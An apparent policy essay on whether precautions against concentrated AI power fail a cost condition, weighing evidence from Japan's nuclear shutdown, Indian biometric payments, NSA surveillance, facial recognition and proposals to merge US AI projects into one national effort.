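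Another way to break the deadlock is to distinguish doing harm from failing to prevent it. The philosophers John Weckert and Jim Moor argue that duties not to harm are generally stronger than duties to do good. A government might then prefer to risk an attack, which would be someone else's doing, rather than build a tool for a future tyranny. Clarke objects that the duty not to harm does not always take priority. If an innocent man is about to set off a bomb by mistake, you may knock him out with a rock to save the people nearby. In harder cases, the duties on both sides are of the same kind. A government that broke up its strongest AI project would be partly responsible for any weakness that an attacker then exploited.

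Clarke mainly objects that Gardiner's version escapes the paradox only by covering few cases, chiefly because of the cost condition. Supporters of genetically modified crops say the crops could secure the world's food supply. Their opponents, who often appeal to precaution, reply that the crops are unlikely to do this and that the world could do it by other means, not that food security matters little. Gardiner treats these replies as arguments that the cost condition holds, a reading Clarke finds "highly implausible".

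Clarke is only half right about this. If other methods would feed the world just as well, banning the crops loses little, however much people care about food, and Gardiner's reading works. But opponents cannot fairly dismiss the benefit as unlikely while treating the probability of harm as unknowable. A principle that covers few cases may still be right about those, and Clarke's objection does not settle whether concentrated AI is one of them.

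### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors as a precaution, and by May 2012 none was producing power. Electricity companies burned more imported coal, gas and oil instead, and electricity prices rose. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated how many people died because the higher prices led them to use less electricity.

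Each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single company, which needed government permission to change its prices. Prices rose by 38 percent in Tokyo and 33 percent in Hokkaido, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, but by only about 15 percent in Chugoku and Okinawa, which had used little or none. Because supply costs rather than demand drove these increases, Neidell and colleagues could isolate the effect of price by comparing regions, using monthly data on 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. Households cut their consumption one to two months after a price rise, most of all in winter, and extreme cold then killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

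The study attributes at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to higher prices in those cities, which hold 28 percent of Japan's population. Extrapolating to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. Researchers project 130 deaths from the accident's radiation. Replacing the nuclear power cost about 0.65 percent of national income a year. Judged by its monetary cost alone, this precaution would satisfy nearly every reading of the cost condition, but it may have killed thousands of people.

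The comparison with the accident is weaker than it looks. An earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), suggested that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. A research brief by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) adds an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which brings the accident's toll to 1,362. That is slightly more than the 1,280 deaths in the cities, so the shutdown did more harm only if the extrapolation is sound. However, the evacuation was itself a precaution, so its deaths arguably belong with those from the shutdown. A more serious problem is that the shutdown could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Its deaths should be compared with those from a future accident that it might have prevented, and nobody knows how many there would have been.

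*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) attributes most of the fall in electricity use to incentives other than money. It studies the government's energy-saving campaigns after the accident, whose targets varied by region and over time. The campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. These results cast doubt on price as the main cause of the fall in consumption, but they support the broader conclusion that saving electricity caused deaths.

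Even 4,500 deaths did not bring Japan anywhere near conquest or tyranny. For those who died, the precaution was as bad as any accident. But if policies were judged by the worst outcome for any single person, almost all of them would tie, since somebody dies under each, and Sunstein's paralysis would follow. The argument against concentrating AI therefore has to rest on comparing possible outcomes for a society as a whole. On that scale, several thousand deaths are a loss above the minimum, but decision-makers still have every reason to care about them. A precaution can fail the cost condition by causing deaths even if it leaves the country secure.

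### Dangers nobody has listed

A table of outcomes includes only the circumstances that someone thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add a "residual" circumstance to stand for everything else. They also give each circumstance a weight from 0 to 1, its "degree of membership", which expresses how far the decision-maker counts it as possible. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1, so the decision-maker can raise the weight on entrenchment without lowering the weight on attack.

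Nobody knows the outcomes in the residual circumstance, so Dominitz and Manski only set limits on how much worse one option could be than the other. They then multiply each regret by the weight of its circumstance. The cautious option is the minimax-regret choice if the risky option's largest possible weighted regret in the residual circumstance exceeds the cautious option's largest weighted regret in the listed ones.

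For AI, suppose the danger nobody can describe is the abuse of concentrated power, and that it could make concentration worse than dispersal by as much as 85. If the only listed circumstance is that nobody abuses power, dispersal's largest regret is 10, and dispersal wins if the residual weight is above about 0.12. If attack is also listed, with full weight, dispersal's largest regret is 80, and dispersal wins only if the residual weight is above about 0.94.

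Their version of expected value is more demanding. It clearly favours precaution only if the risky option's smallest possible loss in the residual circumstance, after weighting, exceeds its total advantage in the listed circumstances. With attack on the list, that advantage is 90, so even a guaranteed loss of 85 at full weight would not be enough.

Dominitz and Manski leave maximin out of this part of their analysis because it works poorly with weights. If every outcome is positive, giving an impossible circumstance a weight of 0 makes it the worst case for every option, so all the options tie. They also admit that decision-makers may struggle to assign any weight to a circumstance they cannot describe.

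Their case for precaution assumes that dispersed AI is safe and that the other option could bring unpleasant surprises. Dispersed AI may bring them too, since an enemy might develop a weapon that several separate projects could not organise a defence against. If surprises could make either option worse than the other by up to 85, they add the same possible regret to both and so don't favour precaution.

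## State capacity given up by limiting government AI

Limits on government AI can weaken a state without exposing it to conquest. In a poor country, they can still push people below an acceptable minimum standard of living, because families may need government payments to eat. The loss depends on which government powers a precaution removes, since some are useful only to a tyrant.

### Two kinds of state power

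In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Mann (1984) distinguishes two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with the rest of society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory, which is close to what economists mean by state capacity.

The emperors of Rome and China could have almost anyone within reach killed, but they had trouble reaching most of their subjects. A modern democracy can deduct tax from wages before workers are paid, which no state could do before about 1850, but its ministers cannot execute their rivals. Mann classifies states into four types by how much they have of each of the two kinds of power.

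| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal (medieval European kingdoms) | Bureaucratic (today's capitalist democracies) |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial (ancient Rome) | Authoritarian (Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union) |

A ruler who used AI to become irremovable would need both despotic and infrastructural power, and a precaution can reduce either. Requiring a judge's signature before an AI system carries out a detention order reduces the government's despotic power, though a law-abiding government loses little except speed. If the tax office may not use AI to check returns, the government loses infrastructural power and the public loses revenue. Many precautions reduce both kinds of power. For example, a ban on using AI to identify faces in a crowd stops police from finding a wanted rapist there and from listing who came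 to a protest.

Precautions would give up little if they could remove a state's despotic power without weakening its infrastructural power, which is its ability to carry out decisions throughout society. Mann treats the two as independent in principle, but he adds that a state able to enforce more rules will make more of them, and so becomes more likely to wield despotic power over individuals and marginal minorities. He also remarks that if a despot took over a modern state, nobody could hide. A decent government that builds a database of its citizens also leaves it to its successors.

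Infrastructural power has grown for centuries, while despotic power has risen and fallen without any trend, so better administration does not seem to produce tyranny by itself. Mann also suspects that despotism reduces a state's administrative reach. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably lost some of theirs this way, and neither mobilised its people for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. But a government staffed by obedient AI systems might be despotic without losing reach, so the historical pattern is weak evidence about AI.

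### The argument that the loss is large

Someone who thinks that limits on government AI fail the cost condition could argue as follows.

1. Weak states fail their citizens, who go without money, services or safety that the law promises them.
2. AI would make states considerably stronger.
3. A state that restricts its own use of AI stays weak.
4. Therefore, people lose a great deal under precaution, and decision-makers have good reason to care about it.

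The first premise is plainly true of many countries. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar 2016) cites case studies in which 70 to 85 percent of the money meant for the poor never reached them. It is harder to show that a new technology can fix this, because the officials who steal the money usually also have to operate the technology. The paper reports one of the few large experiments on the question.

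### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh had two large welfare programmes for the rural poor. One guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year, and the other paid pensions to people who could not work. Local officials recorded who had worked and for how long, so they could claim wages for work nobody had done. The state government decided to introduce "Smartcards" linked to each recipient's biometric data. Locally hired bank employees would check the recipient's identity and hand over the cash in the village.

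Muralidharan and colleagues persuaded the government to introduce the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people. They compared subdistricts that had the new system with those still waiting for it. After two years, only about half of the payments in the first group used the cards. The results include everyone in those subdistricts, whether or not their payments used the cards, so they measure the effect of the reform as it was actually carried out, including its failures.

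Workers received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Households' earnings from the work scheme rose by 24 percent, although the government spent no more on it. The extra money had previously been stolen. The share of funds that went missing fell by an estimated 12.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, in the work scheme and by 2.8 points, or 47 percent, in the pension programme.

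The proportion of households that reported working on the scheme rose by 7.1 percentage points, from 42 percent, although critics had feared that faulty machines would turn away people entitled to money. Officials had been claiming wages in the names of real people who got neither work nor pay. Once those people had to prove their identity to collect the money, the officials' best option was apparently to give them the work. About nine in ten recipients who had used the new system preferred it.

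The work scheme's cards cost $4 million to introduce and run. They saved workers time worth an estimated $4.5 million and reduced theft by $38.5 million a year. Most of the reduction in theft is a transfer from corrupt officials to poor workers, so it does not make the country as a whole richer, but few people would give the officials' loss as much weight as the workers' gain.

This strongly supports the claim that better administration can matter a great deal to people who have little. Other governments, especially those that most need such a system, may not be able to copy the project. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out that Andhra Pradesh had more administrative capacity than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into it.

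### Whether AI would do the same

Current AI systems can do far more than check someone's identity. They could answer claimants' questions, look for fraud in millions of tax returns or draft decisions on benefits. The direct evidence that they make a government more effective is much thinner than the evidence for the cards. In late 2024, the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months. They estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to a 2025 report by the Government Digital Service. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

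Both trials used models now two years old, and an assistant that drafts emails is a poor test of what AI could do for a tax office. The second premise is probably true. But the Indian results suggest that much of the improvement may come from reorganising the work. Muralidharan and colleagues found that payments became faster in every village that switched to the new system, whether or not people had a biometric card. Only the reduction in theft depended on the cards. This comparison was not randomised, so it is less certain than the main results.

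It also gives a rough measure of what different restrictions would have given up. A complete ban on biometric identification might have preserved the faster payments, worth about $4.5 million, but lost most of the $38.5 million a year in reduced theft. That loss could leave a poor household without an adequate income, so the ban would fail the cost condition even on Rawls's reading. A law forbidding the police to search the payment records would have given up none of these gains, and a right to have a human review a refused payment would have cost only the reviewer's wages.

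The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. A state can restrict its use of AI and still become much stronger, if it restricts the uses that help a ruler control people and permits those that help officials deliver what people are already legally entitled to. The Indian reform did not require the strongest AI systems or unrestricted use of them. The argument does succeed against crude bans on a whole technology, particularly in poor countries.

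Policing is a harder case, because finding people who don't want to be found helps both honest detectives and secret police.

### American telephone records

After the September 2001 attacks, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting telephone records in bulk. The records listed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable grounds to link it with terrorism. The search then returned the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If everyone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach over a million people.

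Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, then examined it with access to classified documents. PCLOB (2014) concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value" in protecting the country from terrorism. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The records mostly gave investigators further leads on known suspects, which largely duplicated the FBI's own work.

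The board saw no sign of deliberate abuse, but it thought that routinely collecting a whole nation's calling records "fundamentally shifts the balance of power between the state and its citizens", because a future official could use the records to blackmail or harass people. It also expected journalists' sources and members of controversial groups to use the telephone more cautiously, even if no one looked at their records.

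Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those connected with particular search terms. A 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that this narrower programme had produced only 15 intelligence reports and had only twice given the FBI information that the bureau did not get elsewhere. The board attributed part of the poor yield to changes in technology.

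The government therefore seems to have lost almost nothing by giving up bulk collection. The FBI was already gathering most of the same information by other means, which weakens the possible defence that a tool may be useless for seven years and prevent a massacre in the eighth. That defence would be good if the records were the only way to find the plotters.

The result may not carry over to AI. NSA analysts had to start from a phone number they already suspected. An AI system could search every record at once for patterns no analyst would think of, and might find plotters the old programme missed. It could also find every journalist's sources, which helps to explain why the AI company Anthropic has refused to permit mass domestic surveillance with its models. AI probably makes such records more valuable and more dangerous to hold, so a 2014 finding that the programme had minimal value is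 not enough to show that the same restriction would give up little today.

### Facial recognition and crime

Facial recognition provides more direct evidence, since it is a form of AI and many police forces use it. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) compares 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020, using differences in when they adopted the technology. In cities that adopted it, rates of homicide and felony violence were lower than the comparison would predict. The study found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The reductions were larger in cities that adopted the technology earlier, which the study presents as a sign that the benefits grow over time.

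If this is right, restricting facial recognition leads to deaths that no sum of money can make up for. But a police department that buys facial recognition may also be buying better cameras or reorganising its detectives, and these changes could reduce violence too. The result for early adopters is also slightly suspicious, because facial recognition was much less accurate then. On race, Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) reached a different conclusion, finding in data on 1,136 American cities in 2016 that police use of the technology contributed to a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates.

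Bans offer a more direct test of what precaution gives up. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), a University of Virginia undergraduate thesis, studied eight municipal bans that took effect in Massachusetts between June 2019 and December 2021. Most categories of crime showed no statistically significant change after a ban, but property damage rose and motor vehicle theft fell. Testing many kinds of crime will turn up a few such changes by chance, and the pandemic disrupted crime everywhere during these years. Eight towns may also be too few to reveal a modest effect on a crime as rare as homicide. The thesis is some evidence against a large loss, but not against a small one.

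Some police forces lack the data to tell what they gave up by limiting facial recognition. A legal settlement tightened Detroit's rules, and officers there used the technology 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, which was 91 percent less than in 2023. According to the local news site BridgeDetroit, the department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or a conviction.

### Live cameras in London

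London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to any match. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, from scans of more than three million faces. More than a quarter of the arrests concerned violence against women and girls. The system raised ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten involved Black people, though the force considers the sample too small to be significant.

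The police have since tried fixing cameras to lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, a south London district. In six months, more than 470,000 people walked past them and officers made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. Crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than a year earlier, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Without figures for a similar district that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of this fall the cameras caused.

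If London switched the cameras off, it would lose somewhere between a few of those 962 arrests and nearly all of them, plus any deterrent effect the cameras have on crime. Police would have found some of these suspects anyway, at a traffic stop or at a relative's house. They would have missed others, such as a man whom the courts had wanted for nearly ten years until the cameras found him at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025.

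### A restriction with exceptions

The European Union's AI Act gives up less state capacity than a full ban would. Since February 2025 it has forbidden police to use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A member state must first pass a law allowing these exceptions, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

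Rape and kidnapping are on the European list of crimes, and police in Croydon arrested suspects wanted for each. Other arrests in London would fall outside the list. In July 2025, cameras in Lewisham led officers to a man who was on the watchlist because a court had restricted his internet use. He turned out to be hiding his browsing history and went to prison. A city under the European rules would give up arrests like his. It would probably also lose some arrests for serious crimes, since cameras that run every week pick up people nobody expected to be there, and a court may be unwilling to approve such regular use.

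Even so, the rules preserve the uses with the highest stakes. It is hard to argue that losing the rest, mostly arrests for lesser offences, leaves anyone below an acceptable minimum. On Steel's and Shue's readings of the cost condition, decision-makers can care about those arrests and still judge the loss small compared with the danger.

A restriction on facial recognition is also easy to undo. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that Virginia was about to end its ban on local police use only a year after approving it, and that New Orleans, where reported homicides had risen 67 percent in two years, might follow. Being easy to undo makes the loss of state capacity smaller, but it also weakens the protection, since a would-be despot would appeal to the same fear of crime.

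### The same technology after unrest in China

In "AI-tocracy" (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on protests and other unrest. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the unrest caused the purchases, they used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but not what the police would otherwise buy. They also found that the purchases worked. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets produced less unrest where the police had already bought more of the technology. The firms that won the contracts then developed more new software, for private customers as well as for the state.

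The study shows that facial recognition weakens protest, one of the ordinary ways people resist a government. In Mann's terms, rulers have put infrastructural power to despotic use. Fewer protests do not amount to entrenchment, however, and the Chinese Communist Party had held power for more than sixty years before it had any of these cameras.

The facial recognition equipment in Croydon could also be used to identify protesters, but its current use differs in who goes on the watchlist and who can object. The Metropolitan Police deletes the biometric data of passers-by who do not match, and a court has found its facial recognition policy compatible with human rights law. The Home Office plans an independent watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The police give up hardly any arrests under these safeguards, because they have no legitimate need for a list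 of protesters.

These safeguards hold only while the government obeys courts. A ruler who had stopped obeying them could change the watchlist in an afternoon and use the cameras already in place. To prevent that, a country would have to limit the equipment itself, including the number of cameras and whether a central office can connect them. Such limits would mean fewer arrests. Britain is instead adding equipment. The police plan to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho, and Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, reports that 100 London officers are testing handheld devices that scan people's faces on the street.

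The choice between the two kinds of limit depends on how likely a lawless government is, which nobody knows. Limits on equipment would satisfy the cost condition in a city where the cameras mostly catch minor offenders. Such limits would be much harder to justify if the American study of 268 cities is right about homicide.

### Past trades of liberty for security

Supporters of precaution sometimes appeal to history instead of measuring the loss in each case. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, makes this kind of argument in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). Barak acknowledges that the threats behind past restrictions of liberty were often real. There were many Soviet spies in the United States during the McCarthy era, and the NSA was dealing with real terrorists when Snowden worked there. But Barak writes that "in hindsight we realized that the tradeoff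 wasn't worth it", and concludes that no single body should have a monopoly on advanced AI, even in the name of safety.

PCLOB's findings support Barak on the telephone records because the programme achieved almost nothing, which made any sacrifice of liberty too much. They therefore do not show what to do about a tool that works. The McCarthy era is a different sort of example, and the essay does not estimate what the investigations achieved or how much security milder ones would have provided.

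Two cases are also a small sample, and both are well known because people came to see them as scandals. A surveillance power that prevented crimes for decades without scandal would be less likely to come to mind. Fingerprinting may be one example. The police keep biometric records of a great many people, and few citizens of democracies think it was a mistake to allow this. London's cameras could come to be seen either as a scandal or as worthwhile.

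Barak's essay also recommends being empirical about both the risks and how well safeguards work, which is better guidance than its historical claim. On present evidence, ending bulk telephone collection gave up almost nothing, and a narrow restriction on live facial recognition gives up some arrests. Forbidding biometric payments in a poor state could deprive people of food they need. To know which of these cases its own restrictions resemble, a government would need to record what each use of AI achieved, which Detroit's police did not do.

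## Security given up by keeping several AI projects

A country that falls behind a hostile power in AI may never get the chance to correct its mistake, whereas a city that regrets banning facial recognition can lift the ban. This worry usually concerns the United States, where several companies build frontier models. Some people argue that the American government should merge these companies' efforts into one national project. If the government refuses for fear of what a single project could do at home, they expect China to overtake the United States.

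The argument has three premises:

1. AI capability decides the balance of power between countries.
2. Merging a country's developers into one project increases its lead over rivals.
3. A country that loses its lead cannot get it back.

If all three are true, keeping several projects could end in foreign domination, which would lower the minimum that precaution is supposed to guarantee.

*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra 2026) supports the first and third premises. Cotra expects every country's armed forces to come to depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI. She also explains how a small lead could become overwhelming. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and at present a few months makes little difference. But if AI systems took over AI research and made it ten times faster, a three-month lead would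 contain two and a half years of progress at the old speed. Cotra is writing about one company outgrowing its competitors and its own government, but a gap between two countries would widen in the same way.

Neither premise is certain. A weaker country with nuclear weapons can still deter a stronger one, and a lead in AI does little for armed forces that hardly use AI. Countries have also caught up before. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States did. That precedent is only mildly reassuring because AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can help design better versions of itself.

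How much security a country gives up by keeping several AI projects depends on the second premise, that merging them would increase its lead. If merging adds nothing to the lead, the country loses no security by keeping the projects separate, however much the lead matters.

### Calls for a national project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would begin to ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. He expected the national security agencies to become heavily involved "in one form or another".

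*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* sets out the premises behind this forecast. Spending, computing power and algorithmic efficiency would each grow about a hundredfold, this growth would be enough to produce AGI, and AGI would be essential to military competition. According to the essay, all of this is plausible, but a government takeover does not have to follow.

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a national "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Berg and Ho add that the Department of Energy has repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) emphasises espionage instead, arguing that private labs are too exposed to Chinese spies and saboteurs for the government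 to leave things as they are.

By late 2026 the government had not merged any of the AI projects. On 29 September, at a White House lunch, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a commitment described as "morally binding". *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since invoked the labs' promise under the "White House Accords" to establish safety standards, in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

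The United States is therefore already keeping several AI projects, apparently by default rather than from fear of entrenchment. Aschenbrenner's forecast period has another year left, so this could change quickly.

### What a merger would do to the lead

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the effects of a merger one by one. Pooled computing power is the main reason to expect a longer lead. Separate companies train their own models on their own chips, and much of this work duplicates a competitor's. A single project could use all the chips to train one model.

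Bureaucracy and lost innovation would work against this. A project of that size, closely tied to the government, would probably make decisions more slowly. With fewer developers, there would also be fewer independent attempts to find something better. A monopoly could take its time improving its models because it wouldn't risk losing customers to a competitor with a stronger one. Forethought notes that teams inside one project might still race each other, so some competitive pressure could remain.

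China's response might cancel the gain from merging American AI projects. China could merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster and more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips.

How much this response matters depends on what China would do anyway. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, predicts that China will unify its computing power in a single national effort while several American companies keep growing separately. If so, keeping the American projects separate would not keep China's developers apart, and merging them would provoke China less than Forethought fears.

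A lead is valuable partly because it lets a country pause. If the United States is a year ahead, it can stop for six months to check that its systems are safe and still be in front. But politicians who had founded a project to beat China might find it very hard to pause it, however far ahead it was. Separate companies can also give up some of their lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

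Forethought concludes that it is unclear how merging AI projects would affect the American lead. Its best guess is that a merger would not make the United States significantly more likely to reach AGI before China, and would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It has little confidence in this view, which could be wrong if, for example, China cannot get enough chips to compete or the merger goes surprisingly smoothly.

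The note does not estimate the size of any of these effects, so its verdict could hardly be firmer than "unclear". That verdict is enough to undermine the claim that a country will fall behind if it refuses to merge its AI projects, but it does not show that the loss is small enough to meet the cost condition.

### Theft

A rival that can copy the leader's models does not have to develop equally good ones itself. If China could steal every new American model three months after its completion, it would never be more than three months behind, no matter how many chips the American projects pooled.

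Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, because attackers would have fewer security systems to choose from and the project would have more money for protection and access to the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. Some weaknesses depend on the number of staff and buildings, so a large enough single project could have more of them than several small ones combined. The government could also provide good security to several companies, or require it of them. Forethought is unsure whether the extra protection would outweigh the stronger incentive to attack.

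One published objection to this analysis is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Adding projects also adds people who could talk carelessly or work as spies.

Suppose, for illustration, that three projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of having their best model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one of them is robbed is about 27 percent. If one project is careless and has a 30 percent chance, the combined chance rises to about 43 percent. A single project would therefore have to be several times as likely to be robbed as a well-run separate one before merging made theft more likely. Attackers might have a strong enough motive to target a single project for that to happen, but that is a strong assumption.

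The security objection to keeping several projects is weaker when they are not equally advanced. A thief who robs the least secure project gets only what that project has, so if it is six months behind the leader, the stolen model is too. A government could also improve security at the least secure project by imposing the same standards on every developer, without merging them.

A merger also does not guarantee secrecy. Soviet spies obtained bomb designs from the Manhattan Project, even though it was a single project under military guard. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. If so, merging the labs without better security would put all their secrets in one place, where spies already on the staff could find them.

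### How much computing power a merger would add

The effect of pooling resources is easier to quantify. Berg and Ho, writing for the research group Epoch AI in July 2025, estimated what a national project could achieve by the end of 2027. They assumed it would spend about the same share of national income each year as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. Apollo's peak share was 0.8 percent, which would be about $244 billion today.

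On Berg and Ho's projections, the project could use the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. These would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, but they think the government could arrange this. The chips could train a single model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. The table compares this with the amounts used to train some existing models.

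| Training run | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **Most Claude models released in 2026** | Below 10²⁶ |
| **Grok 3**, the largest run when Berg and Ho wrote | About 4 × 10²⁶ |
| **A national project at the end of 2027** | About 2 × 10²⁹ |

The national project's run would be about 500 times as large as Grok 3's, but most of this difference would not come from merging projects. Epoch had been studying whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, they would grow about 32-fold in the two and a half years to the end of 2027 without any national project. The project would make the largest run roughly 16 times larger again, equivalent to two more years of growth.

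Pooling alone accounts for about one of those years. Berg and Ho calculate that it would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have. The other year depends on measures such as building power plants faster and using more of the available chips to train one model. The government could also help separate companies get more electricity. On this estimate, refusing to merge would by itself lose about a year's growth in computing power.

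Even this estimate may be too high, because Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller trial runs before a giant training run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, took longer to train than expected and required much more human effort.

A government could also recover some of the loss without merging the developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power was equivalent to about 20 million H100s in May 2026, with most of it in use outside the frontier developers. Merging those developers would not add the chips that others are using. To get more of those chips used for frontier models, a government could pay for them and divide them among several companies.

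### Computing power and better algorithms

A year's growth in computing power may be worth much less than a year's lead in capability. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that improvements in algorithms have dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than a quarter of what Grok 3 used, and one two-thousandth of what Berg and Ho projected for a national project. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

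A bigger initial training run does not always produce a more capable model. Among OpenAI's models, o3 was worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting text, which is what models learn in their initial training. But o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. Kaplan attributes o3's higher score to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes.

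The figure for Claude covers only "most" models, so the largest and strongest ones may have used more, as a reply in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. With four or five times as many chips, researchers could test more ideas. Merging would also combine methods that competing companies now keep from one another, a gain that Berg and Ho's estimate leaves out. But better algorithms come from people trying different approaches, and a single management might back fewer of them. A year is therefore a reasonable guess at what pooling adds, but the true figure could be well above or below it.

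Losing a year would not necessarily put the United States behind. AI 2027 forecasts that by the end of 2027 each of the two or three largest companies will have 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and all of China about 12 percent. The largest American company alone would then have 1.25 to 1.7 times as much as China, and three merged companies would have about four to five times as much as China. On these figures, a merger would greatly increase an advantage that the United States would already have.

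Kaplan's point about algorithms makes this less reassuring. If a frontier model requires fewer chips than people thought, American companies gain less by pooling theirs, but China's chip shortage also holds it back less. The same forum thread discusses this problem for treaties that would slow AI by monitoring large collections of chips, since a secret project could use a smaller collection. A country that relies on its lead in chips should therefore worry more about theft of its methods than about its chips being split among several owners.

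### Two routes to rule by a few

Falling behind a foreign dictatorship could itself lead to entrenchment. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It combines gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and its uncertainty ranges are wide. It is one person's considered judgement and should not be treated as a measurement.

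In this account, most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company would have to overcome its own government, which can foresee the danger and has the means to stop it.

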